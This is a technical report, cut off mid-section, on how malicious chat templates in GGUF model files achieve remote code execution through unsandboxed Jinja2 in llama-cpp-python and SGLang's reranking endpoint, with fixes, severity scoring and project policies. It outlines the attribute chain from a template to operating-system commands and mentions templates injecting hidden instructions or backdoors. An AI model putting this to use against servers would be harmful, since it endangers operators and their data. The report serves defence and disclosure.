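# Malicious chat templates and tokenizer files: how a model file can run code on an inference server

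## Model files, chat templates and the servers that load them

A language model is distributed as a set of files. Most of the bytes are weights, the numbers that training produced. The rest include a tokenizer, which turns text into the numbered tokens a model reads and back again; configuration settings; and a chat template, a short program that turns a list of messages into the exact text the model reads. An inference server is the software that loads these files and uses the model to answer requests. Well-known examples are SGLang, vLLM and llama.cpp's server.

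The server runs the template, so whoever wrote the template has some influence over what the server does. In some inference software, this has allowed remote code execution, in which an outsider's code runs on the victim's machine with the rights of the attacked program. Tokenizer and configuration files can also lead to code execution, because they can name Python code for the server to import. Even without running attacker code on the server, a template can do harm by adding hidden instructions to the text sent to the model.

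### From a list of messages to a reply

A chat application sends the server a list of messages, each with a role and some content. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, which runs the largest public site for sharing models, lists the common roles as "system" for instructions on how the model should act, "user" for the person, and "assistant" for the model's own earlier replies. A model cannot process this list directly. It only continues a sequence of tokens, and the conversations in its training data were flat strings with special markers showing where each turn began and ended.

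The server therefore first renders the template, which means running it on the list of messages to produce a single string. The tokenizer converts that string into token numbers. The model then predicts one token at a time until it produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. The tokenizer converts the new tokens back into text, which the server returns as the reply.

A server loads a model once but renders its chat template again for each chat request. Until the first request, the template may be only a string in memory, so a malicious template may not run until someone sends a message.

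By default, the template comes from the model's own files, so the program that runs on each request is the one the files' publisher put there. The operator can replace it with a start-up option, according to vLLM's *openai compatible server* documentation, and a server with no template returns an error for every chat request. A client normally cannot replace it, because the server accepts templates sent inside requests only if the operator turns on a setting that is off by default, according to Red Hat's documentation for vLLM.

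The llama.cpp project describes its server as a C/C++ web server with routes for chat, embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and reranking (sorting documents by their relevance to a query). *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) cites an internet-wide measurement that found more than 320,000 publicly reachable, self-hosted language model services.

### A harmless template at work

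Most chat templates use the language of Jinja2, a Python template engine that web developers have long used to fill in pages. Hugging Face's *Template writing* guide has an example short enough to follow by hand. In plain English, its instructions are:

1. For each message in the list, write a marker that names the message's role, a line break, the message's content, and the marker that ends a sequence.
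2. If the caller wants a reply, write the marker that names the assistant's role, and a line break.

The first instruction is a loop and the second is a condition. Suppose the list holds two messages from Hugging Face's other guide. The system message is an instruction to be a friendly chatbot that talks like a pirate, and the user message is a question about how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting.

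On its first pass, the loop writes the system marker, then a new line with the pirate instruction, immediately followed by the end marker. On its second pass, it writes the user marker, then a new line with the question about helicopters and another end marker. There are no more messages in the list. The server has requested a reply, so the condition is true, and the template then writes the assistant marker and a line break.

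The result is one string that ends where the assistant's answer should start, and the model continues it. Hugging Face warns that without the last marker, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

The template produced the entire rendered string and could have added any other text. If it had added a second system marker followed by a sentence, the model would have received that sentence in the same form as the operator's real instruction.

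### Why templates became programs

Chat templates began as a fix for a formatting problem. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B share a base model but use different markers because their developers trained them on differently formatted conversations. Hugging Face's *Chat Templates*, the post that introduced the feature, warned that using the wrong format usually causes a severe, silent loss of quality. Storing the right format with the tokenizer meant that users no longer had to guess it.

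Running a model without its proper template can make it perform much worse. Patodiya tested two files of a coding model, deepseek-coder-6.7B, that had no template, so the software running them used a generic one. Of 30 answers, 28 ran on into invented chat turns. With the proper template, one file went from solving 16 of 164 tasks to 98, and the other from 18 to 101. Stripping the template from an untrusted file is therefore a poor defence, but replacing it with a known good copy does not reduce quality.

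A fixed form with blanks could handle the pirate conversation, but it can't handle what models do now, such as tool calls. An application can offer a model a set of functions, such as a calculator or a web search, and the template has to describe them in the notation the model learned in training. Cohere's Command-R learned its tools as Python function headers, but applications supply them as JSON, so its template converts the JSON, including the types, into Python headers. A template must also write out the model's past calls and their results. Hugging Face notes that templates with features like these can run past 100 lines.

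Reasoning models added more logic to chat templates. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) examines the template for Alibaba's Qwen-3 models. When the caller switches reasoning off, the template inserts an empty reasoning block at the start of the reply, which leads the model to skip its step-by-step reasoning. The template also searches backwards through the messages, skipping tool results, to find the last one a user wrote. It keeps the reasoning after that message and drops everything earlier. It also checks whether a tool's arguments are already text, to avoid encoding them twice.

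Templates for models that accept images are also more complicated, because a message's content can now be a list of typed parts (text or image) instead of a plain string, and the template needs a branch for each type.

Chat templates need loops, conditions, variables and string handling, all of which Jinja2 provides. Hugging Face's software gives templates two functions, one that raises an error and one that returns the current date and time. Templates can also call ordinary Python methods on the values they receive, for example to trim the spaces around a message. In template injection, an attacker exploits this access to Python by getting the engine to evaluate the attacker's own expressions.

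### Inside a GGUF file

Most people who run models on their own hardware download them as GGUF files. The format's specification, *gguf.md*, comes from ggml, the project whose library underlies llama.cpp. One of the format's stated aims is single-file deployment, meaning that one file contains everything needed to load the model. The file's parts come in a fixed order.

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
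| Header | Four bytes that spell GGUF, the format's version, the number of tensors and the number of metadata entries |
| Metadata table | Named values, including the model's architecture, its licence, the tokenizer's vocabulary and the chat template |
| Tensor table | The name, dimensions, number type and position of each tensor (a block of weights) |
| Padding | Zero bytes up to the next alignment boundary, by default a multiple of 32 |
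| Weights | The tensors themselves, nearly all of the file's size |

Each metadata entry has a key, a type and a value. The chat template is stored under the key `tokenizer.chat_template` as a string, the same type as the author's name or the licence. The specification describes it in one line as a Jinja template for the input format the model expects, and links to Hugging Face's documentation. That entry sets no limit on the template's length or contents. The template is a program, but it is easy to mistake for a descriptive label because it is stored among them.

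Other entries can record who quantised the model and where the original came from. These are plain strings too, and whoever writes the file fills them in.

Because the metadata comes first, anyone can inspect a template without downloading the weights. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) audited popular GGUF repositories by fetching only the first 8 to 16 megabytes of one multi-gigabyte file from each. Düzgün (2026) points out in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that loaders read only the byte ranges that the tables point to, so they ignore extra bytes after the last tensor.

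Models in other formats come as a folder. The weights are in their own files, often in the Safetensors format, and the template is either in a field of `tokenizer_config.json` or in a separate file, `chat_template.jinja`. AWS's *Handling Custom Chat Templates and Tokenizers* advises customers to use only one of these places, to avoid confusion over which template applies. The field in `tokenizer_config.json` can hold several named templates, such as a default and one for tool use, so a person who checks a folder by hand may have more than one template to read.

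When someone converts a model folder to GGUF, llama.cpp's conversion code copies the chat template into the new file's metadata. A change titled *gguf-py : add support for chat template jinja files* extended this to templates stored in separate files. A malicious template in the source folder is therefore copied too, and the person converting the model can also replace a harmless template with a malicious one.

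### Who makes the files people run

Developers usually publish their models at full precision, typically 16 bits per weight. Most people's computers can't hold a large model in that form. Quantisation shrinks the model by storing each weight in fewer bits, often four, which reduces quality somewhat. Developers often leave this work to volunteers and registry operators, who upload the quantised models under their own names.

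Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, counted over 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 Hugging Face repositories as of April 2026. GGUF made up roughly 89.5% of the site's quantised releases. The files contained only 3,130 distinct chat templates, or about one for every 57 repositories, which is consistent with people copying templates along with the models they belong to.

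Downloads concentrate on a much smaller group of publishers. Liu and Tsai took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories in August 2026, of which 198 held usable weights, and found 61 publishers behind them. They write that the quantiser is usually not the developer, and usually supplies the non-weight parts of the file, including the tokenizer and template. So even when the developer's own release is safe, the template a user runs may have come from a third party.

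Taking down a model's original upload does little about the copies already made from it. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) examined models whose publishers had removed the safety training, and found that other people had repackaged each original 2.4 times on average, into GGUF and similar formats. The number varied widely, and one publisher's 192 originals had roughly 1,800 repackaged versions.

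A repository's name also reveals little about what is inside. Patodiya traced one file in the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, to three uploads on Hugging Face. Two matched it byte for byte under unrelated names, and the third had identical weights. Users could download the same weights from all four places and reasonably believe they had four independent conversions.

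### The attacker

From here on, this report assumes an attacker who can only publish a file. The attacker Fogel and colleagues describe takes a legitimate GGUF file, replaces its template, leaves the weights unchanged and uploads the result to a public site. This attacker has no access to the training data and no control over the machine that will run the model. A real uploader could also tamper with the weights, but attacks on templates do not depend on it.

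The victim is a developer or company that downloads the file and assumes the template is the original. High download counts encourage that assumption, although they show only that other people downloaded the file too.

This attacker is weak by the usual standards of computer security because they cannot log in to the server, change its settings or choose who downloads the file. The attack can only work through the server's normal handling of the file, either when the server loads it or when someone else's request causes the template to render. How much the attacker can do depends on the flaws in the server's software.

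Security researchers track such flaws by CVE identifier, a unique catalogue number for each publicly known vulnerability. For example, CERT/CC, which coordinates vulnerability reports at Carnegie Mellon University, used CVE-2026-5760 in an April 2026 notice about SGLang. A CVSS score rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, based on factors such as whether an attacker can reach the software over a network and whether a victim must first do something. Both the identifier and the score apply to the vulnerable software, not the malicious file, and any number of files can exploit the same flaw.

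## How a chat template becomes running Python

Template injection is an attack in which a template engine evaluates expressions that the attacker wrote. Kettle's *Server-Side Template Injection* first documented it for websites in 2015. For the attack to work, some of the attacker's text must become part of the template's source, and the engine must evaluate that source on the server. The attack can lead to remote code execution but doesn't always, because the damage depends on what the engine's expressions can reach. According to *Server-side template injection*, a guide from PortSwigger, where Kettle is director of research, the flaw poses no real risk in rare cases, but most of the time its impact can be catastrophic.

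### Text as a value and text as a template

Suppose a company's mailing software greets each customer by first name. The template is a fixed string with a placeholder, and the software passes the name to the template engine separately, as a value. If a customer registers a template expression as a first name, the engine copies it unchanged into the e-mail without parsing it.

In the flawed version in PortSwigger's guide, the programmer joins the name to the greeting before passing the combined string to the engine. The engine treats the whole string as source code, so it evaluates the customer's expression along with the programmer's. PortSwigger compares this mistake to SQL injection, in which a user's text ends up inside a database command.

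The attack doesn't require such a mistake when customers can write the whole template. Kettle found marketing applications, wikis, blogs and content management systems whose developers deliberately offer this feature.

The messages in a chat request are values, so if a user types a template expression into a chat window, the server passes it to the model as text without evaluating it. The text might still mislead the model.

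The chat template is source code, and its author is whoever published the model file. This is a case of the deliberate kind, because the file format is designed to let the publisher supply a program. PortSwigger's first recommendation, to let no user submit or modify templates, is hard to follow here. A server that applied it to publishers would have to ignore the template in every model file and find a trusted one elsewhere. Kettle quotes a rule from the documentation of FreeMarker, a template engine for Java, that developers should consider templates part of the source code. Under that rule, anyone who runs a GGUF file from a stranger is also running code that the stranger wrote.

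By default, vLLM refuses chat templates that clients send in requests. It checks both the request's template field and the extra template arguments that a client may pass, and its error message describes the template as "untrusted". It does not apply this check to the template in the model's files, although the operator may know no more about that template's author than about the client.

### From a dot to the operating system

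According to Jinja's *Introduction*, Jinja2 compiles each template to Python code, which then runs to produce the text. Expressions in the template therefore operate on Python objects inside the server's process.

Template authors usually use a dot to read part of an object, as in `message.content`. According to the Jinja documentation, the engine first looks for a Python attribute named `content` on the object. If there is none, it looks for an item stored under that name. If that fails too, it returns an undefined value, which prints as nothing by default.

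For a message, the second lookup finds the content. But the first lookup happens at every dot, and in ordinary Jinja2 it covers all the attributes that Python gives an object, including the internal ones that describe what the object is and where it came from. Python has these attributes so that debuggers, test tools and libraries can examine a running program. In a template, they form a path from any value at all to the operating system:

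1. Every value in Python is an object, even a constant typed into the template, and every object has an attribute that gives its class.
2. Every class has an attribute that gives its parent class. The parents lead up to a single root class, from which all the others descend.
3. The root class can list the classes directly beneath it. A running server has hundreds of these, some from Python and some from the server's libraries.
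4. A loop goes through the list and picks out, by name, a class that leads back to a module (a file of Python code). The module gives access to Python's built-in functions.
5. One of those functions imports other modules. The template uses it to import the module for operating system functions, and calls one that starts a command.

The fourth step uses the same kind of loop that a harmless template uses to write out the messages. None of the steps requires a bug in Python or Jinja2, corrupted memory, or a guessed password.

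Restricting what the server passes to the template does not help much because, as the first step shows, an attacker can start from a constant and needs none of the server's data. Jinja's developers still sensibly recommend passing only relevant data and avoiding objects whose methods have side effects. Jinja2's sandboxed environment blocks this path by refusing to read the internal attributes, which is its main function.

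Templates in other engines can also run code, sometimes more directly. Mako, a Python engine, accepts blocks of plain Python inside a template, so an attacker can simply import the operating system module. FreeMarker, a Java engine, comes with a class for running external commands, and Kettle found that a template could create an instance of it by name. In Velocity, also for Java, Kettle used a helper object for inspecting classes to reach the part of Java that starts processes. Kettle demonstrated general attacks on five popular engines (FreeMarker, Velocity, Smarty, Twig and Jade), some of which had sandboxes meant to make untrusted templates safe. *A Survey of the Overlooked Dangers of Template Engines* (Pisu, Maiorca and Giacinto, 2024) later examined how susceptible template engines are to remote code execution, and treats it as a critical concern for web applications.

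Kettle argued that preventing injection is the job of the developers who build on a template engine, unless its makers advertise it as suitable for templates from users. Jinja2 provides a sandboxed environment for untrusted templates and a plain one for everything else. A developer writing an inference server has to choose between them, and it is easy to choose wrongly if the template looks like just another setting in the model file.

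### The llama-cpp-python flaw of May 2024

The llama-cpp-python package lets Python programs use llama.cpp and includes its own server. In May 2024, the security researcher Patrick Peng (retr0reg) showed that a GGUF file could run commands through the package. The flaw is CVE-2024-34359, which the security company Checkmarx nicknamed "Llama Drama".

Peng's advisory is listed in the open vulnerability database OSV as *GHSA-56xg-wfcc-g829* (2024). It traces the template from source to sink, meaning from where an attacker's data enters a program to where it does damage.

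The process starts in the constructor of the package's `Llama` class, which runs when a program opens a model. The constructor reads the file's metadata into a dictionary. It then uses the template only if the calling program has not named a chat format or supplied its own code for formatting chats, and the metadata contains an entry called `tokenizer.chat_template`. A program that names a format itself therefore avoids this path, whatever the file contains.

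Next, the constructor checks whether the template matches a format the package already knows. If it does, the constructor records the format's name and does not compile the template from the file. This step saved work in common cases and happened to keep some templates away from the dangerous code. But it was not a safety check, because templates the package did not recognise, which would normally include malicious ones, went straight to the next step.

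For an unrecognised template, the constructor takes the string from the metadata and looks up the text of the model's start and end markers. It passes all three to the `Jinja2ChatFormatter` class, which creates a plain `jinja2.Environment` and compiles the string. Peng singled out the line that creates the environment as the mistake, since the package could have used the sandboxed environment there. When the constructor finishes, the attacker's template is compiled Python in the server's memory, but its command has not yet run.

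The sink is the formatter's `__call__` method, which runs when a program requests a reply to a list of messages. It renders the template with the messages, the two markers, any tools and a function for raising errors. During rendering, Python follows the chain of attributes and runs the attacker's command with the rights of the process that loaded the model.

Peng demonstrated this with a small Qwen chat model with half a billion parameters. Peng opened the model file in a hex editor (a program for changing individual bytes) and replaced the original template with a malicious one, then loaded the model and asked it what the meaning of life is. A shell command in the template created an empty file in the machine's temporary folder. Any other shell command would have worked, including one that opened a connection to the attacker's machine.

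Peng's template replaced all of the model's formatting, which would probably have spoiled its answers. An attacker could instead keep the original lines and add to them, so that the model would answer as usual.

OSV lists 42 affected releases, from 0.2.30 to 0.2.71, and version 0.2.72 has the fix. Its changelog, reproduced in Safety's *PyPi* (2024), contains two security changes. The first, written by Peng, fixes the flaw in the advisory. The second moved the package's remaining Jinja chat templates to the immutable sandbox, a stricter variant that also stops a template from altering the lists and dictionaries passed to it. The commit list of llama-cpp-python (2024) dates both changes to 10 May 2024, and the title of the second describes the result as rendering all Jinja templates in that sandbox.

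Checkmarx also credits the release with better input validation, but neither change's title mentions it. Validation would have been an odd fix anyway. GitHub filed the flaw under CWE-76, which covers software that fails to neutralise special characters in its input. Neutralising them makes some sense for a website that pastes a customer's name into a greeting, but a chat template can't work without them.

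### Loading, compiling and rendering

The trace separates three moments that accounts of the flaw often run together.

| Moment | What happened in llama-cpp-python | How often | State of a malicious template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading | The constructor read the file's metadata | Once per loaded model | Text in memory |
| Compiling | The formatter class turned the template into Python code | Once per loaded model | Python code whose command had not started |
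| Rendering | The formatter's `__call__` method ran that code on a list of messages | Once per chat request | Running, with the server's rights |

In Peng's account, the victim had to load the model and then start a chat, and the code ran at the second step. SC Magazine wrote that the model could execute code "upon loading or initiating a chat session", which suggests that either step was enough. News reports and summaries of flaws like this one commonly say that the code runs when the server loads the model. NVD's *CVE-2024-34359 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw, matches the trace. It describes the constructor parsing the template without a sandbox and `__call__` rendering it to build the prompt.

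The confusion is understandable because loading and compiling both happened inside one constructor, and a developer saw only one step, opening the model. The advisory's wording adds to it by using "loads" for the line that compiles the template and, at one point, calling `__call__` a constructor, although that method runs only when something calls the finished object.

Chat messages are safe as values because the package had already compiled the template when the first message arrived. The step that turns text into code was over, so rendering could only look the message up and copy it into the prompt.

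Loading a suspicious model on an isolated machine and watching for strange processes will not reveal malicious code in its chat template, because that code runs only when the template is rendered. The test has to include at least one chat request. Even then, it may miss the code, because a template can contain a condition that runs the code only for certain messages.

If the package's verbose setting was on, an operator could have noticed the template before it ran. The constructor printed the file's metadata, including the template, and printed the template again after failing to recognise it. The attacker's source code would have been in the log before the first user arrived. But somebody would have had to read it, and most people don't read a long tool-call template closely.

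The person who triggers the attack can be innocent. Peng used a harmless question about the meaning of life, and any other chat message would have worked. A firewall that blocked strangers' requests would not have prevented the attack, because an employee's first question would have triggered it. The command would run again with every later question unless the attacker had written the template to prevent that.

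A program that made no chat requests, such as one that used the package only to continue plain text, would not have rendered the template because it had no list of messages to format. It could load a malicious file for months without harm, then run the attacker's command once a developer added a chat feature.

Some servers can render the chat template during start-up. vllm-mlx, an inference server for Apple computers, has a `--warm-prompts` option that takes a file of system messages the operator expects to use. At start-up, the server runs a one-token chat completion for each message and keeps the intermediate results for later requests. Otherwise, the first request is slow because the model has to process the whole system message, which can take several seconds with a large model.

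The entries in that file are lists of chat messages, according to vllm-mlx's *vllm_mlx.prompt_warmup*, so the server has to format them with the model's template, as it would a client's messages. The template therefore runs before any client has connected. An operator could fairly say that the code ran when the server loaded the model, although loading and rendering are separate steps in the software.

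On a server with the warm-up option, starting the server is enough to run the template. In llama-cpp-python, as Peng traced it, the template ran only when somebody sent a chat message. Warming up does not make a template more dangerous. If the server renders templates in an effective sandbox, the sandbox applies at start-up as well.

Jinja's *Sandbox* shows the engine raising its security error during rendering, when a template tries to read a forbidden attribute. Even with the sandbox fix in version 0.2.72, a file like Peng's could therefore load normally and then fail at the first chat.

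### The count of 6,000 models

The best-known figure for this flaw comes from Checkmarx's *Llama Drama*, which estimated that more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face were at risk. The post describes those models in three ways. Its summary calls them vulnerable and says they use llama-cpp-python and Jinja2. Its introduction calls them "potentially vulnerable". Later, it describes them as GGUF models with templates, which makes them "potentially susceptible to similar vulnerabilities". Checkmarx does not explain how it counted them.

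Only the third description fits how model files work. The person who downloads a GGUF file chooses the software that runs it, so the same file might run under llama.cpp's own server on one machine and under a Python package such as llama-cpp-python on another. The flaw Peng reported was in the package, not in the GGUF files. The 6,000 models are best understood as ones that someone could have opened with the vulnerable package, which might then have rendered their templates. Checkmarx does not say that any of them was malicious.

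News coverage made the number sound firmer. SC Magazine reported that more than 6,000 models use the package, Jinja2 and the GGUF format. Kovacs wrote in SecurityWeek, in *Critical Flaw in AI Python Package*, that the 6,000 models "are impacted". Only people running an affected version of the package had to act, and updating it was enough to fix this flaw. The number did not mean that thousands of files on Hugging Face contained something dangerous or that their publishers had to repair them, though a reader could easily take it that way.

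The count also does not measure the attacker's opportunities, because one malicious file is enough for an attack and the attacker can start from any popular model. If the original has no template, the attacker can add one by editing the file's metadata.

Calling a model "vulnerable" because it has a template and a suitable format produces a count that tracks the format's popularity. By that measure, the 1.8 million GGUF files that Fogel and colleagues later counted would mean the danger had grown enormously since 2024, even if every user of llama-cpp-python had installed the fix.

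Checkmarx doesn't report how many machines ran versions 0.2.30 to 0.2.71 and opened files from publishers their owners had no reason to trust, or how many malicious templates were in circulation. Those two numbers would be better measures of the harm.

OSV's May 2024 entry gives the flaw a CVSS score of 9.6 out of 10, and MITRE's *llama-cpp-python vulnerable to Remote Code Execution by Server-Side Template Injection* (2024) gives it 9.7. The US cybersecurity agency CISA assessed the flaw on 15 May 2024, in an entry that CIRCL (2024) republished. It rated the technical impact as total and exploitation as proof of concept, meaning that a working demonstration existed but CISA had recorded no attacks. It also judged that attackers could not automate the attack, which fits a flaw that depends on a victim choosing to download a file, load it and start a chat.

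## The SGLang flaw of 2026: severity and responsibility

Nearly two years after the llama-cpp-python flaw, the security researcher Stuart Beck found the same mistake in SGLang (CVE-2026-5760). A GGUF file with a malicious chat template could run Python code on the server through the part of SGLang that reranks search results. SGLang is open source and, according to its own package page, runs on more than 400,000 GPUs.

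### How the reranking endpoint came to run templates

Many search systems first use a fast method to pick out documents that might answer a query. A slower model then scores each of them for relevance, a step called reranking. An application sends a query and a list of documents to the server's `/v1/rerank` address, and the server returns the documents with their scores, highest first.

SGLang's *Rerank models* describes two kinds of reranking model. A cross-encoder reads the query and a document together and produces a score directly, so it needs no chat template. The other kind is an ordinary language model, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Reranker, trained to judge whether a document fits a query. The server computes the score by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to "yes" and "no" as the next token, without waiting for a written answer.

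A language model of this kind needs a template because it has to receive the query and document in the format it learned in training. SGLang's *Rerank Models*, an earlier version of the same page, covered only cross-encoders, which suggests that the endpoint gained its template code later, along with the yes-or-no models. The developers probably wrote a separate renderer for reranking instead of using the one for chat because a reranking request contains no conversation, only a query, some documents and an optional instruction.

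The separate renderer is in `serving_rerank.py`. CERT/CC traced the flaw to a helper function that created an unsandboxed `jinja2.Environment`, the class that llama-cpp-python used until May 2024.

SGLang examines the chat template to tell the two kinds of model apart. If the template is a reranker prompt, the server uses yes-or-no scoring. Otherwise, it returns an error with advice to restart the server in cross-encoder mode. The vulnerable version checked for a fixed sentence from the standard Qwen3 reranker prompt. It sent any template containing that sentence to the unsandboxed renderer, so the publisher of a file could in effect choose which server code processed it. Beck's demonstration file included the sentence to reach that renderer.

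The sentence itself is harmless and also appears in genuine Qwen3 rerankers, so searching a model collection for it would mostly turn up legitimate files.

CERT/CC's notice describes the endpoint as using a cross-encoder, which is misleading here. The cross-encoder in SGLang's list has no chat template, and the sentence that triggered the vulnerable code path belongs to the other kind of model.

Once an operator had loaded the malicious file, any normal reranking request would run the attacker's code. The code was in the template, so the query itself could be as ordinary as a customer's search for shoes. On a server open to the internet, the attacker could also send the request and so choose when the code ran. SGLang's error message for other models implies that the endpoint also accepts requests on servers that run ordinary chat models, so operators may have been exposed even if they never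 intended to run a reranker.

The one-sentence description in the CVE Program's official catalogue entry, *CVE-2026-5760* (2026), makes the common mistake of describing the code as running when a malicious file "is loaded". CERT/CC's longer account gives the correct order of events.

### From the notice to the fix

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | CERT/CC reserved the CVE identifier |
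| 20 April | CERT/CC published its notice, with no response from SGLang's maintainers and no patch |
| 27 April | CERT/CC last revised the notice, which still reported no patch |
| 29 April | SGLang's maintainers merged a fix, and CERT/CC added a link to it in the CVE record |
| 16 May | SGLang released version 0.5.12, the one after the fixed version |

CERT/CC had recommended replacing the plain environment with Jinja2's immutable sandbox. According to *CVE-2026-5760*, a database entry that the cloud security company Wiz labels as AI-generated, a community contributor made this change, and 0.5.11 was the first fixed version. GCVE's *CVE-2026-5760* (2026) republishes data from NVD, whose analysts also marked every version before 0.5.11 as vulnerable and tagged the same code change as the patch.

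SGLang's package page for 0.5.11 does not mention the flaw, so an operator who relied on it would not learn that the upgrade was urgent. CERT/CC last revised its notice two days before the fix, so a reader could wrongly conclude that no fix exists. To confirm that an installed copy has the fix, an operator can check which environment the helper function in `serving_rerank.py` creates.

The CVE record also identifies the affected software by a single code revision instead of a range of versions. Tools that compare version numbers could make little use of the revision until NVD added the range.

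The notice appeared 13 days after CERT/CC reserved the identifier. Neither the notice nor the CVE record gives the date when Beck or CERT/CC first wrote to the maintainers, so it is unclear how long the maintainers went without replying. The security research group Antiproof had the same experience. Its *Three RCEs in SGLang* describes reporting three different flaws on 10 March 2026 and having no reply when CERT/CC published them on 15 May. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains six different vulnerabilities including RCE, data exfiltration, and credential disclosure*, published on 30 July, again reported no patches and unsuccessful attempts at coordination.

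The maintainers were doing some security work during this period. CERT/CC noted in July that they had begun to replace pickle, a Python storage format that can run code when a program reads it. They accepted the template fix nine days after the notice became public. The problem seems to have been at least partly in how they responded to private reports, and public notices may have prompted them to act when private reports had not.

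### Evidence of attacks

Beck published a working demonstration, which attackers have been able to copy since April. There is no confirmed case of anyone using the flaw against a real victim. On 20 April, CISA classed exploitation as proof of concept. Wiz reports, in an undated entry, that the flaw was not in CISA's catalogue of known exploited flaws.

The same entry contains a vaguer statement that several sources had reported exploitation. The statement names one website but no victim, date or incident. It could easily refer to news coverage of Beck's demonstration, so it is weak evidence of an attack.

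GCVE also lists an EPSS score, which uses a flaw's features and the public activity around it to estimate how likely exploitation is in the next 30 days. On 13 October 2026 the score was 1.1%, higher than for about two-thirds of scored flaws. It does not count actual attacks. Some attacks could go unrecognised, because a victim would have to connect a strange process on the server with a string inside a model file.

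### Recomputing the severity score

CERT/CC assigned the CVE identifier but no severity score. CISA added a CVSS score of 9.8 about half an hour after the record appeared. CISA assumed that an attacker could reach the flaw over a network without special difficulty, an account on the server or action by anyone else, and that an attack would cause a complete loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability.

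In version 3.1 of CVSS, the score for a flaw like this is the sum of an impact part and an exploitability part, rounded up to one decimal place. Complete loss on all three counts makes the impact part 5.87. The exploitability part is a product:

exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges × user interaction

CISA's assumptions give factors of 0.85, 0.77, 0.85 and 0.85, which make the exploitability part 3.89. Adding the impact part brings the total to 9.76, which rounds up to a score of 9.8.

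If a victim has to do something, the last factor falls from 0.85 to 0.62, which lowers exploitability to 2.84 and the score to 8.8. If the attack also counts as local instead of coming over a network, the first factor falls from 0.85 to 0.55, which lowers exploitability to 1.83 and the score to 7.8. The impact part stays the same because the attacker's code can do equal damage in all three cases.

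The official entries for two other flaws use the middle set of assumptions. OSV's *vLLM has Hardcoded Trust Override in Model Files Enables RCE* (2026) concerns malicious model repositories, and OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) concerns malicious weight files for PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. Both flaws scored 8.8, with user action required. CVE-2026-4372, which also requires a victim to load a malicious model, scored 7.8.

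The 9.6 for llama-cpp-python is close to CISA's 9.8 but can come from different CVSS settings. CVSS also has a setting called scope, which changes when damage crosses from the vulnerable software into something under separate security control. A changed scope raises the impact part slightly and multiplies the sum by 1.08. The result is 9.6 for a network attack that requires user action and changes the scope.

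| Assumptions | Exploitability | Impact | Score | A flaw with this score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, no user action | 3.89 | 5.87 | 9.8 | SGLang, CVE-2026-5760 |
| Network, user action | 2.84 | 5.87 | 8.8 | vLLM's trust override |
| Local, user action | 1.83 | 5.87 | 7.8 | CVE-2026-4372 |
| Network, user action, changed scope | 2.84 | 6.05 | 9.6 | llama-cpp-python, CVE-2024-34359 |

The case for 9.8 rests on what happens after the hardest step, getting an operator to load the malicious model. Once a server is running that model, the attacker needs no more help and can exploit the flaw with a single request over the network. But an attacker who scanned the internet and found a thousand vulnerable SGLang servers could not use the flaw against any of them until an operator had loaded the attacker's file. CVSS scoring takes into account whether anyone besides the attacker has to take part,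 and here the operator does.

The case for 7.8 is that the CVSS standard treats an attack as local when it depends on tricking someone into opening a malicious document, and a model file is much like a document in this respect. *CVE History* on releasealert.dev lists a 7.8 for another SGLang flaw of this kind, in which a script ran an attacker's code when somebody gave it a malicious data file. The reranking flaw differs because the final step is a network request, which the attacker may be able to send.

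The score of 8.8 therefore fits best. It reflects both the operator's choice and the network request, and it is consistent with the vLLM and PyTorch entries. CISA's two assessments are hard to reconcile. It judged that attackers could automate the SGLang attack but not the one on llama-cpp-python, although both require someone to load a malicious file and a later request to trigger it.

The flaw is "critical" at 9.8 but "high" at 8.8, which can matter to a company that sets patching deadlines by category. The difference would matter less to a project with rules like vLLM's. vLLM's *Security Policy* defines "critical" flaws as those that can be attacked without interaction or privileges, which would exclude this one, but vLLM prepares fixes for critical and high flaws the same way, privately and before public disclosure.

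People also use scores to compare flaws that do different things. The Hacker News cited a vLLM flaw, CVE-2025-61620, alongside the SGLang flaw as an example of the same attack surface. The vLLM flaw scored 6.5, and vLLM's own scheme uses scores from 4.0 to 6.9 for problems that do not let an attacker run code.

None of the scores measures how likely a particular operator is to load a malicious file. Whether the flaw is rated 7.8 or 9.8, a company that tries out strangers' GGUF files on a public server should treat it as urgent, while one that runs only Alibaba's original reranker faces little risk from it.

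### What the projects tell operators

The llama.cpp project has the most explicit policy on untrusted models. The early 2026 version of its *Security Policy* defines these as models that come from unknown developers or use data from unknown sources. It tells users to always "execute untrusted models within a secure, isolated environment such as a sandbox". It adds that trust is a matter of degree and that no reliable method exists for detecting malicious models.

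The same policy excludes everything in its advice on secure use, including the part on untrusted models, from what the project considers a vulnerability. Yet it also lists the code that reads model files as covered. If a malicious file makes that code misbehave, a reporter and a maintainer could both cite the policy and still disagree about whether the bug counts.

The volunteers who maintain llama.cpp had already tightened the policy in January 2026. The contributor ngxson (2026) wrote in *security* that the change was meant to "narrow down the scope of what we consider a vulnerability". A narrower scope saves the maintainers from handling reports about problems they do not think they can solve.

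vLLM's policy on models is mostly a referral. It sends readers to PyTorch's policy for advice on "how to securely interact with models", and to its own security guide for its assumptions. That guide, vLLM's *Security*, is long and specific about other kinds of trust. It warns that anyone who can write to the server's cache may be able to run code, and that operators must treat endpoint plugins as part of the trusted code base. It has no section on untrusted models.

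As far as its repository shows, SGLang had no security policy when Beck's finding became public. The open-source project index ecosyste.ms found no security policy file in the repository in late May 2026. Operators and researchers therefore had no statement from the project about whether a model's template could run code or how the maintainers would handle a report.

PyTorch makes such a statement plainly in its policy for TorchServe, a server that loads models from archive files. It tells users that the server executes arbitrary Python code packaged in the archive, and advises them to audit that code or get it from a source they trust.

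### Whether the operator accepts the risk

llama.cpp's policy comes close to an argument that malicious templates are the operator's problem. Its steps can be set out as follows:

1. A model from an unknown publisher may be hostile, and its files may contain code.
2. An operator can avoid the danger by choosing a different publisher or isolating the server.
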